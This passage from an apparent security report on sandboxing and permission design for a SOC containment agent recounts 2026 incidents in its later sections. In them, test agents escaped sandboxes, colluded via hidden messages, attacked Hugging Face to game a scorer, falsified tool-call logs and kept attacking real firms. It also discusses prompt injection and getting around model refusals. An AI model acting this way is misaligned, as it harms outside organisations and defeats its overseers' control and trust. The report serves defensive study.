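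Strict limits do the most harm in an incident that the company did not plan for. Suppose malware spreads to 60 office laptops in half an hour. The example policy lets the agent isolate five machines an hour, so 55 infected laptops have to wait for an analyst. If planted text had instead tricked the agent into isolating healthy laptops, the same limit would have protected nearly all of them. The company could raise the limit whenever a separate detector confirms the malware, but it would then have to maintain another rule and trust another system.

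Sometimes none of the permitted actions helps. If an intruder steals an employee's password and logs in to the company's cloud storage from a computer abroad, isolating the employee's laptop would cut off the employee and leave the intruder connected. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their list favours containment, and that patching a machine or undoing a configuration change would require a longer list or a person's approval. But a longer list would give an attacker more actions to choose from.

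Refusals can also cause problems. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult may push people towards tools with less oversight. In AgentCap, each refused call lowers the agent's trust score, and with the default settings three in a row remove all its permissions. That would stop a hijacked agent quickly, but it might also let an intruder disable the company's defences by planting text that provokes three refusals.

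The gateway's records can help a company decide which limits to relax. If the gateway refuses a request and analysts repeatedly carry it out by hand, the company could add a narrow rule allowing it. If the refused requests mostly come from planted text or confused targets, the limit is working as intended.

These rules apply only to calls that pass through the gateway. Shi and colleagues point out that the version of Progent that runs as a separate proxy can't control tools built into the agent. A script that the agent runs while decoding evidence may also contact another machine without making a tool call, and only the environment around the script can prevent that.

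## Isolating the agent from what it could damage

The policy gateway can't control what an intruder's script does once the example agent starts running it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (2026), by the company's AI Red Team, therefore advises setting limits in the operating system, where they apply to every program in the sandbox.

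### Five layers of isolation

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs make requests to it, called system calls, to open files, start other programs or send network traffic. Someone who exploits a bug in the kernel can often take over the whole machine. The machine that a sandbox runs on is called the host, and sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the code inside them can reach.

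The lightest layer is a set of operating-system restrictions on an ordinary process. The script runs directly on the host, and the kernel refuses it any file or network address that the rules don't allow. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox of this kind, built from Linux features that need no administrator rights. It adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's start, and a test database ran as fast inside it as outside. The script still makes its system calls to the host's kernel, so a kernel bug would breach the sandbox. Wang and Zheng don't claim protection against such bugs, and they recommend a small virtual machine for running hostile code from many different users. A rule that allows too much would also breach the sandbox, and upkeep is mostly working out which folders each tool needs.

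A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the machine's processes and network. Like a restricted process, though, it shares the host's kernel, so it does not always isolate the program better than a tightly restricted process would. Most operations teams already know how to run containers, so they take little work to maintain, though somebody has to patch both the host and the container's software.

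Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox products on one server in *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026). They ran the same short Python job 100 times in each product, counted the kinds of system call that reached the host's kernel, and checked 28 places where a sandbox might reveal details of the host:

| Product | Type of sandbox | Kinds of system call reaching the host | Host details revealed (of 28) |
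|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | 62 | 10 |
| gVisor | Container with an intermediary kernel | 41 | 2 |
| microsandbox | Small virtual machine | 25 | 0 |
| E2B | Small virtual machine | 13 | 0 |
| Arrakis | Small virtual machine | 8 | 1 |

Daytona revealed details about the host, including the serial numbers of the host's disks. Daytona also runs its containers in a privileged mode that switches off several standard protections, so a carefully configured container would isolate an agent better than Daytona's do.

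gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This intermediary runs as an ordinary program, handles the container's system calls itself, and makes only a limited range of calls to the real kernel. An attacker would normally need a bug in the intermediary and then another in the host's kernel. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, calculations and memory access run at full speed, while system calls, network traffic and file operations can slow down. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, puts the cost at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection and 20% to 40% for reading files in sequence. The model behind those agents took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply, so the network delay was negligible.

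The larger drawback of gVisor is compatibility, because its developers had to rewrite functions that Linux programs rely on. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) compares gVisor with ordinary containers on 74,379 coding tasks. At first, 85.18% of the tasks passed in gVisor and 86.78% in ordinary containers. After engineers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, fixed the faults they found, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91%. Malware is a harder case than these coding tasks because the intermediary kernel reports a version number containing "gvisor", so a malicious program can detect the sandbox and behave harmlessly.

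A small virtual machine (microVM) has its own complete kernel and runs on hardware imitated by a program called the virtual machine monitor. It shares the physical processor, the memory and the monitor with the host. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that code inside the microVM would have to escape through the monitor to reach the host's kernel. AWS uses Firecracker, a monitor of this type, to run customers' code in two of its cloud services.

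gVisor did better than the small virtual machines on one measure. Andronchik and Lokhmakov listed 14 kernel features that have figured in past exploits, and code could reach 5 of them in gVisor, 7 to 12 in the small virtual machines, and 11 in the container. This doesn't make gVisor the strongest of the three. An attacker who exploits such a feature in a virtual machine usually gains control only of that machine's own kernel, and still has to get past the monitor.

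But virtual machines can fail too. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a researcher challenged GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from a standard virtual machine, and it succeeded three times, even after the researcher had updated the software. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the researcher's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has "simply too much attack surface", including features as innocuous as a display. A small virtual machine leaves out most of those features, which is a good reason to prefer one, though the test doesn't show whether it would have contained the model.

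The outermost layer is a separate account and network. The company runs the sandbox in a cloud account that contains nothing else of value and has no route to its laptops or servers, so an attacker who breaks out of the virtual machine finds little to damage. The sandbox account and the company's main account still share the cloud provider's systems and any connection or login that works in both. A key like the one stolen from the European Commission, which had management rights over other accounts, would breach this layer. Code runs no slower in a separate account, but staff have to maintain a second set of logins, network rules and logs, and evidence has to cross from one account to the other. There seem to be no published measurements of this extra work. The company can combine this layer with any of the other four.

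### What the layers cost to run

Published start-up times vary widely, partly because researchers stop the clock at different points:

| Type of sandbox | 2026 figures | 2025 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process (Sandlock) | 6 ms | – |
| Docker container | 300 ms | 570 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 680 ms |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | 100 ms | 2,400 ms |

The 2026 figures are approximate and come from Wang and Zheng, who describe tests only for their own sandbox and Docker. The 2025 figures come from *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing product called Edera. These 2025 figures cover the whole time until a container is running, while the lower figure for Firecracker probably covers little more than starting the virtual machine. The software around a container also takes time. In *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines*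 (2026), the component that starts a container needed only about 65 milliseconds.

Slow patching may be a bigger problem than slow starts. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the developers of the underlying sandbox software usually had a fix ready on the day a flaw became public, but products built on that software could take much longer to adopt a new version. Arrakis had last updated its monitor in February 2025, more than 15 months before the study. The self-hosted version of E2B had gone 399 days without an update to its monitor. A company could therefore choose the stronger type of sandbox and still be exposed to flaws that the underlying software's developers fixed a year ago.

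Tencent had a financial reason for choosing gVisor. Tan and colleagues say that small virtual machines need dedicated physical servers, while gVisor can run inside the ordinary virtual machines that cloud providers rent out. The difference in cost matters a lot at millions of sandboxes a day. The example company might open only a few dozen, so it can afford a small virtual machine in a separate account for any script that an intruder may have written.

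### Controls around the sandbox

NVIDIA's guidance requires three controls: blocking network access except to approved destinations, blocking writes outside the workspace (the folder set aside for the task), and blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are. It recommends others, such as keeping secrets away from the agent, preventing reads outside the workspace, clearing out old environments, and giving the sandbox its own kernel. It makes sense to require network controls but only recommend a separate kernel, because an attacker who can send data out through an open connection doesn't need a kernel bug. But NVIDIA wrote the guidance for coding agents, and a SOC that runs intruders' code on purpose should probably treat a separate kernel as mandatory too.

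**Egress.** An allow-list specifies the destinations the sandbox may contact, and the network blocks everything else. It has to cover DNS look-ups as well, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up. One of OpenAI's agents used this route in 2026 to reach an outside chatbot. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) removes the problem by giving a small virtual machine no network card. The machine can only pass requests to a program on the host, which looks up names itself, refuses internal addresses, and connects only to the address it has checked. A request to a destination that isn't on the list waits up to two minutes for a person's approval.

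An agent can still leak data through an approved destination. Ghosh notes that the system controls which services the agent contacts but not what it sends them, and that a service which fetches things on request could pass the data on. Wang and Zheng add that many services can share one network address, so a rule may need to name the exact web host and path. The example agent can avoid these problems when it decodes a script, because the decoder needs no network access, so its allow-list can be empty.

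**Writes.** Configuration files need special protection because other software acts on them. Many coding agents run scripts named in their configuration files, often outside the sandbox. If an attacker plants text that gets an agent to edit such a file, the attacker's code may run the next time somebody opens the project. NVIDIA says only a person should be able to change these files, by editing them directly, and the agent shouldn't even be able to request approval for a change. For the example agent, the protected files would include its standing instructions and the gateway's rules.

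**Secrets.** Keeping passwords out of the model's input is not enough if they are still in the sandbox. An agent in a shared environment may be able to read settings and configuration files that contain secrets, so a malicious input could trick it into revealing them (InfoQ, 2026). In Ghosh's system, the virtual machine holds only a placeholder, which the program on the host replaces with the real secret when the agent sends a request to the service that uses it. The malicious version of Trivy, which searched for keys on the systems it ran on, would have found no usable keys in such a machine. But a hijacked agent could still make any request that the service accepts with that key, so the key also needs narrow permissions.

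If the agent reuses a sandbox, something an intruder left behind in one case could affect the next. Using a new sandbox for each case and deleting it afterward prevents this, but the company needs to save the decoded script and the logs as evidence first. In an investigation that runs 30 commands, starting a new small virtual machine for each command would add 72 seconds, at 2.4 seconds each. Starting one virtual machine for the whole case and running each command inside it as a restricted process would add 2.6 seconds, of which the restricted processes account for 0.2.

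Sandboxes take even longer to start when they have to load large libraries or data sets. *Readie* (2026) describes a way to shorten start-up by starting from a saved copy of a machine's memory. It also warns that some other fast designs let separate requests share live memory, which can weaken the isolation between them. In a SOC, that could expose evidence from one case to hostile code from another.

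### A checked exit to production

The example agent needs a path to the laptops it isolates, so the company can only choose how the agent's requests get out. The Australian Signals Directorate advises against poorly governed connections that let AI start actions directly in operational systems. Meanwhile, companies are giving agents more access to such systems. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. The paper adds that better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do grows with the agent's access.

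The usual answer is to do the analysis inside a sandbox and send every outward action through one checked exit. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, sets out a design of this kind for agents that manage cloud systems. In the example company, it would have three parts:

1. The decoding sandbox receives a copy of the script from laptop 212. It has no network access and no credentials.
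2. The software that runs the agent's loop sits in a second environment. It can reach the model and the policy gateway, but not the laptops.
3. Behind the gateway, a small service holds the credential for isolating laptops and has the only route to the system that manages them.

Once the gateway allows a request to isolate laptop 212, the service carries it out. Telemetry searches also go through the gateway, to a read-only service. If the intruder's script completely took over the decoding sandbox, it could return misleading results to the agent but couldn't contact any laptop.

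GitHub uses a similar arrangement for agents that work on code. The agent has read-only tools, no access to secrets, and network access limited to an allow-list. It describes the changes it wants, and a separate job with its own limited permissions applies them after a series of checks. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists four security principles: layering defences, keeping secrets from agents, staging and vetting all writes, and logging everything. A code change can usually wait for these checks and a reviewer, but a SOC has less time when an intruder is active, so the automatic checks on its agent's proposed actions have to be fast.

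Podala Narasimha also wants the production system to enforce its own rules. For example, the system that manages the laptops could reject requests from the agent's account to isolate a server, even if somebody stole the credential and bypassed the gateway. The design is only a proposal, with no measurements of how well it stops attacks or how much it slows the agent down.

The agent must not be able to tamper with the gateway through which its traffic leaves. If the gateway, its credentials and its logs are on the same machine as the agent, a single escape could expose all of them. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in one virtual machine and these controls in another, and uses processor features to protect each from the other and from the host. The rules and credentials should then stay safe even if the agent takes full control of its own virtual machine.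 In tests on a development board, file performance and the delay on short network messages worsened by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more. The lost bandwidth would matter for an agent that copies whole disks for analysis, but hardly for one that exchanges short texts with a model.

A single exit is also a single point of failure. Ghosh's system stops the virtual machine if it can't keep a required record. That prevents unrecorded actions, but an intruder who disabled the exit would also stop the agent from isolating anything. The company's analysts therefore need their own way to isolate a laptop without the gateway.

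### Work that can run offline

Some security work, such as malware analysis, doesn't require access to the company's production machines. Analysts can examine a suspicious file and produce a report using a sandbox. Some malware does little until it gets a response from its controller on the internet, so analysts can run imitation internet services inside the sandbox.

Keeping the sandbox offline is harder if the model runs at an outside provider, because the agent's loop needs a connection to it. The company can run a smaller model on its own hardware, as the SOC that Hahn and colleagues studied did, or it can keep the loop outside the sandbox and send only commands in. The second option leaves the malware without a network connection, but text from the file still reaches the model and could mislead it.

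Attack simulation can also run offline if the agent attacks a copy of the network. The copy needs its own accounts and passwords, since a real password left in it could work on the real network. The results depend on how closely the copy matches the real network, and it may lack the forgotten server or odd configuration that an intruder would exploit. Testing the live network gives more realistic results but risks an attack going beyond its agreed scope.

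People who build a test network may also wrongly believe it is sealed off. In an SC Media commentary, Ziv Karliner recalls that in 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of internal security tests and into Hugging Face's systems. Before starting an agent, the company could try to reach the internet and its production network from inside the sandbox and confirm that every attempt fails.

### Why a sound sandbox can still fail

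A sandbox that can reach other services is only as secure as those services. Suppose the sandbox has a 2% chance of a breach in a year, and it can reach six services, such as a software library and a ticketing system, each of which also has a 2% chance of a flaw that would let an attacker through. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.98⁷ ≈ 13%

A perfect sandbox would lower the risk only to 11%, because all six services would remain connected. Keeping the imperfect sandbox and disconnecting three services would lower it to 8%. These percentages are invented, but the company can count its own connections and ask what each one is for.

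An attacker may not need to break any of these services, because software outside the sandbox may trust the agent's output and act on it with permissions the agent doesn't have. At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, researchers from Karliner's company, Pillar Security, presented seven cases in which exchanges between restricted coding agents and trusted software outside their sandboxes broke the intended boundary. Karliner, whose company sells security for AI agents, rightly concludes that the boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output.

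In the example company, the agent might draft a new detection rule after each investigation, and the SIEM might load these rules automatically. Planted text in the script from laptop 212 could mislead the agent into treating the intruder's server as part of a harmless update service. The agent would then write a rule that suppresses alerts about that server, and the SIEM would load it. The SOC could no longer see the intruder, even though nothing had escaped from the sandbox and the agent had never had permission to change the SIEM.

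Tighter isolation of the agent would not prevent this, so the company has to check the output where other software picks it up. Ghosh's system does this for code by returning the agent's changes as a patch and deciding whether to accept each file's changes before writing any files. A person must explicitly approve changes to sensitive files, including those that control what runs automatically after a change. Similarly, the company could let the SIEM load new rules that only add alerts, but hold any rule that suppresses alerts until an analyst has read it.

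## When agents under security test reached real systems

In 2026, several AI developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents under test had acted against real organisations. The agents were playing attackers in exercises that measure how well a model can hack, and nobody had told them to attack anyone outside the exercise. SOC agents do a different job, but these cases show how sandboxes and network limits hold up against a capable agent.

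### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into software through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a secret string that proves it got in. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release.

Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. It could install software packages, but only through an internal service that all the agents shared. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents left each other messages in that service and used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

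Once online, the agents found login tokens accidentally exposed by users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of its production workers and download four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

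OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, study the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task but joined because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

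The trouble started with tasks that no model has ever solved. These were 198 of the 898 tasks, but they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in, but they believed the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's report describes them as looking for solutions to copy. Either way, they didn't need the attack even to cheat, because OpenAI had apparently never switched on the check they were trying to get around.

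OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were probing the research network, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter rules and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day.

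Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about a separate intrusion into OpenAI's systems led responders to files containing Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

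OpenAI then removed the shared service from the test environment, put every agent in a small virtual machine, and at first blocked all outgoing traffic. It also shut down the research model and extended its automated monitoring of what models write while reasoning. OpenAI says the extended monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, which is plausible, although by then OpenAI knew what to look for.

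OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, leaving out the earlier incidents in training and the quality of OpenAI's response. The researchers had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

Wijk and colleagues also disagree with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. They found that about 7% of the transcripts they received contained falsified tool calls, where the record showed one command but the machine had run another. All the examples they found were small tests, but they can't rule out that they missed better-hidden ones.

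### Anthropic's tests, and those of Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations.

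The task was again to capture a flag, this time from a fictional company on a simulated network. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. They did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The models didn't have to break out of the test environment, and they got into the real systems with basic methods such as guessing weak passwords.

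The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. In four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised in every run that the system was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Early on, it reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then talked itself into believing that the internet it saw was simulated. The package ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware, and the model used credentials stolen from that scanner to get further into the company's infrastructure.
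- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The registry's security systems removed the package, but nobody traced it to Anthropic. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers. According to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training.

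A later, much wider search found no other case as serious. A filter first flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic says the four incidents known by then all happened in tests built by the same partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration. Using Claude to check Claude's transcripts is a weakness, though people probably could not have read 9.2 million of them.

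Models from Meta and Google also reached real systems in tests run with Irregular. A company that buys security tests from an outside firm should therefore check for itself that the tests are isolated from real systems, since one supplier's mistake can affect several customers.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI tests models for governments and the public before and after release. In late July it compared a new simulated network with an existing one by running seven models through them, for a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

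The agents were meant to stay within their assigned task, but almost nothing enforced that limit. The sandbox kept them away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. However, nothing stopped them from acting against strangers on the internet, and nobody had told them not to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. In the worst case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, invented several people to vouch for it, and pressed the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

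AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI is now adding finer limits on internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. It published an update on its security changes on 1 October.

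### How long each failure went unnoticed

| Organisation running the test | Activity began | It found out | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face attack) | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | An alert about another intrusion, then contact with Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | April | 23–24 July | 12 to 16 weeks | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | An alert about unusual outgoing traffic |

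The nine-day figure understates OpenAI's delay, because agents had first reached the internet through the shared service on 26 May, eight weeks before it connected them with Hugging Face. Anthropic's delay could also have been longer, since its own monitoring had raised no alarm.

Two of these discoveries came from general security tools and one from reading old transcripts; none came from a monitor built to watch the agents during the test. Stopping the agents was much faster than noticing them. AISI stopped its agents less than an hour after its alert, and OpenAI began stopping its runs about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were, cut them off on 13 July, two days after the attack began.

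### Can the AISI result be read as a rate?

Ten of 122 runs is 8%, but that average mixes very different models. AISI gives the number of runs for two of them, and since the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, the rest follows by subtraction:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
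| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The Mythos 5 runs weren't independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and reused, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence of the model's true rate than nine independent runs would be. Even if all 43 runs had been independent, nine in 43 would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

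The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence, because they averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs would still complete nine without misbehaving about 8% of the time (0.75⁹ ≈ 0.08).

The test conditions also increased the number of cases in which agents went out of scope. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could only solve the task by doing so. AISI points out that this doesn't explain every case, because some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

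Anthropic's review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's share is roughly 1,900 times higher, but it counts any action beyond the test's scope, including failed attempts. It also comes from one hard task with the internet deliberately open, while Anthropic's figure covers a large mix of tests. A SOC can't use either figure to predict how often an agent will misbehave on its network.

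Comparing models under the same conditions is more informative. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that others will install. Models may behave differently on a live network, but the finding is a reason to doubt that the problem will go away as models improve.

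### Would ordinary engineering have been enough?

One reading is that these were familiar containment faults. A connection test before the first run would have revealed the open path in Anthropic's tests. AISI had chosen to leave the internet open and admits that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential to a shared service, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the warnings that OpenAI missed. Anthropic takes this view of its own incidents, calling them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to act as people intend).

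The other reading is that capable agents look for routes their designers did not foresee. OpenAI's case supports it best. After OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, the agents found new flaws, and when they could no longer leave each other messages in files, they hid them in folder names. OpenAI's review of past training found that models were sometimes rewarded for getting around a broken task by probing their surroundings, and that this probing became more common as training went on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that the actions were misaligned with the assigned tasks. Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls this sort of thing "genie behavior".

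Anthropic says its models attacked real companies because they had been told they had no internet access. That is a fair explanation for part of what happened, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept going after recognising that a system was real. It also doesn't explain AISI's results, because Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access. AISI is not yet sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, but it titled its 23 October follow-up *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

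Anthropic finds it somewhat reassuring that its newest model was the one that stopped, but cautions against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. AISI's finding about Astra points the other way, though it concerns another company's models.

The two readings are largely compatible. Stricter engineering would probably have prevented the harm in every case, including OpenAI's, where the flaws were new but the agents could reach them only because the service was there. Removing the service earlier would have made the agents less useful, since they needed it to install software. The second reading raises the standard for how much engineering is enough. A rarely used connection or a shared password might go unnoticed for years among ordinary programs, which don't look for such things, but an agent with an impossible task and plenty of time may well find it.

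This difference would affect how the company with the example agent responds to an incident like the one on 27 June. If a sandboxed agent starts probing the network, staff who assume the fault is harmless will let it finish. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### How the tests differed from normal use

Developers want to measure the most a model can do, so they test it without some of the safeguards that customers would normally have. OpenAI's agents ran without its cyber classifiers, its usual instructions about staying within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky actions. They could also reason for longer than its products allow. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring. AISI says the configurations it tested are not commercially available,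 and it sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

These differences probably matter a lot. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions its customers get could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both companies have an interest in these conclusions, and neither has published an independent check of them. Even a hundredfold cut might not be enough when thousands of agents run at once, because one agent can share what it finds with all the others, as one did with the Hugging Face tokens.

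These assurances also apply less well to a SOC than to an ordinary customer. An agent that tests defences has to do much of what a cyber classifier is meant to block, and GPT-5 refused some of the investigation exercises in SIABench until researchers got around its safety rules. If a SOC obtains a model with fewer restrictions for such work, it will be using the model under conditions closer to those of these tests.

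A containment agent is in a worse position in one respect, because it starts out able to reach machines that people are using. OpenAI's agents had to escape a sandbox before they could touch a production system.

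## Which actions may run without a person's approval

Permissions determine what the example agent can do, but the company also has to decide when the agent must ask an analyst first. Asking before every action gives intruders more time and wears out the analysts, but if the agent never asks, nobody can stop a mistake before it takes effect.

### Sorting actions in advance

A SOC can sort actions by how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it before the harm spread, and how much an intruder could do while the agent waited for an answer. Isolating a receptionist's laptop is a good candidate for running without approval, because one person would lose some working time if the agent made a mistake, and a technician could reconnect the machine in minutes. Deleting logs is a poor candidate because it is seldom urgent and nobody can restore them without a copy.

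The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". It also calls for human approval of state-changing actions. The word "preapproved" suggests that a person could meet both requirements by approving a class of actions in advance, with limits, instead of approving each isolation separately.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could plant text that led it to treat isolating the mail server as routine. The agencies want the agent to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. They also suggest that several agents should agree on actions with moderate stakes, and that high-stakes actions should also need a person's approval. Agents that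 run on the same model may make the same mistake, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

In the example company, the SOC manager should set the classes with the people who run each system, because an analyst may not know that an ordinary-looking laptop in the warehouse prints all the shipping labels.

### An autonomy matrix for the example agent

The Security Autonomy Matrix is a published table for recording these decisions. It has one row for each security workflow and sets a separate level of autonomy for reading, writing, sending messages, spending and deleting. At level 0 a person does all the work, and at level 1 the agent only gives advice. At level 2 the agent acts after a person approves each action. At level 3 it acts alone within set limits, and at level 4 it acts alone and people audit its work later.

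The scheme classes an action as a write if the agent can undo every change in the same system without a saved copy, and as a delete otherwise. Isolating a laptop is a write, because the agent can reconnect it. Killing a process is a delete, because it destroys what the process held in memory, which may be the only evidence of what the intruder did. Quarantining a file is also a delete, because restoring the file depends on a stored copy that the security software eventually discards.

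The example agent's permissions might look like this:

| Action | Kind | Level | Limit or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search telemetry | Read | 4 | Analysts audit the searches later |
| Isolate an office laptop | Write | 3 | Only the laptop named in the case, and at most five an hour |
| Kill a process | Delete | 2 | An analyst first saves a copy of the laptop's memory |
| Quarantine a file | Delete | 2 | An analyst checks what the file is |
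| Isolate a server | Write | 1 | The agent recommends it and a person does it |

The scheme's sample row for isolating machines is more cautious, starting at level 2. The scheme also advises keeping costly or irreversible actions at level 2 or below when an agent reads text that attackers can write, unless the company tightens the agent's limits. Level 3 here therefore depends on the limits on isolating laptops. Level 2 may be too strict for quarantining a file, since wrongly quarantining one document usually does less harm than wrongly isolating the whole laptop. The scheme allows a company to choose a higher level in that case.

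Each row also lists the person who answers for the agent's actions, the harm that could still happen, and the date the permission expires unless that person renews it.

The table should also have a row for closing an alert. This counts as a write because anyone can reopen the alert, but a wrongly closed alert will stay closed unless someone notices the mistake. Some products already close cases without review. The agent in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) closes emails it classifies as harmless so that analysts don't spend time on them. A company that allows this should have someone regularly check a sample of the closed cases.

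### When acting at once is worth the risk

The matrix records a decision but not how to calculate it. A simple calculation uses three quantities: p, the chance that the alert is real; B, the loss the company avoids by acting at once instead of waiting for approval; and C, the harm of acting wrongly. We assume for now that an analyst asked for approval always decides correctly.

If the alert is real, acting at once saves B. If it is false, acting at once costs C, which the analyst would have prevented. On average, acting at once pays when

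pB > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose waiting would cost the company $20,000 if the intrusion is real. Wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500, and wrongly isolating the central login server, which everyone needs to start work, costs $200,000. These are invented figures, but they show how far apart the thresholds can be:

| Target | C | Threshold | Average result of acting at a 16% chance |
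|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $500 | 500 / 20,500 = 2.4% | $2,780 gained |
| Central login server | $200,000 | 200,000 / 220,000 = 91% | $164,800 lost |

In the earlier example with rare attacks, 16% of flags were correct. At that rate, the agent may isolate the laptop immediately but should ask a person before isolating the server. Most of its laptop isolations will be mistakes, but the policy is still worthwhile because each mistake does little harm.

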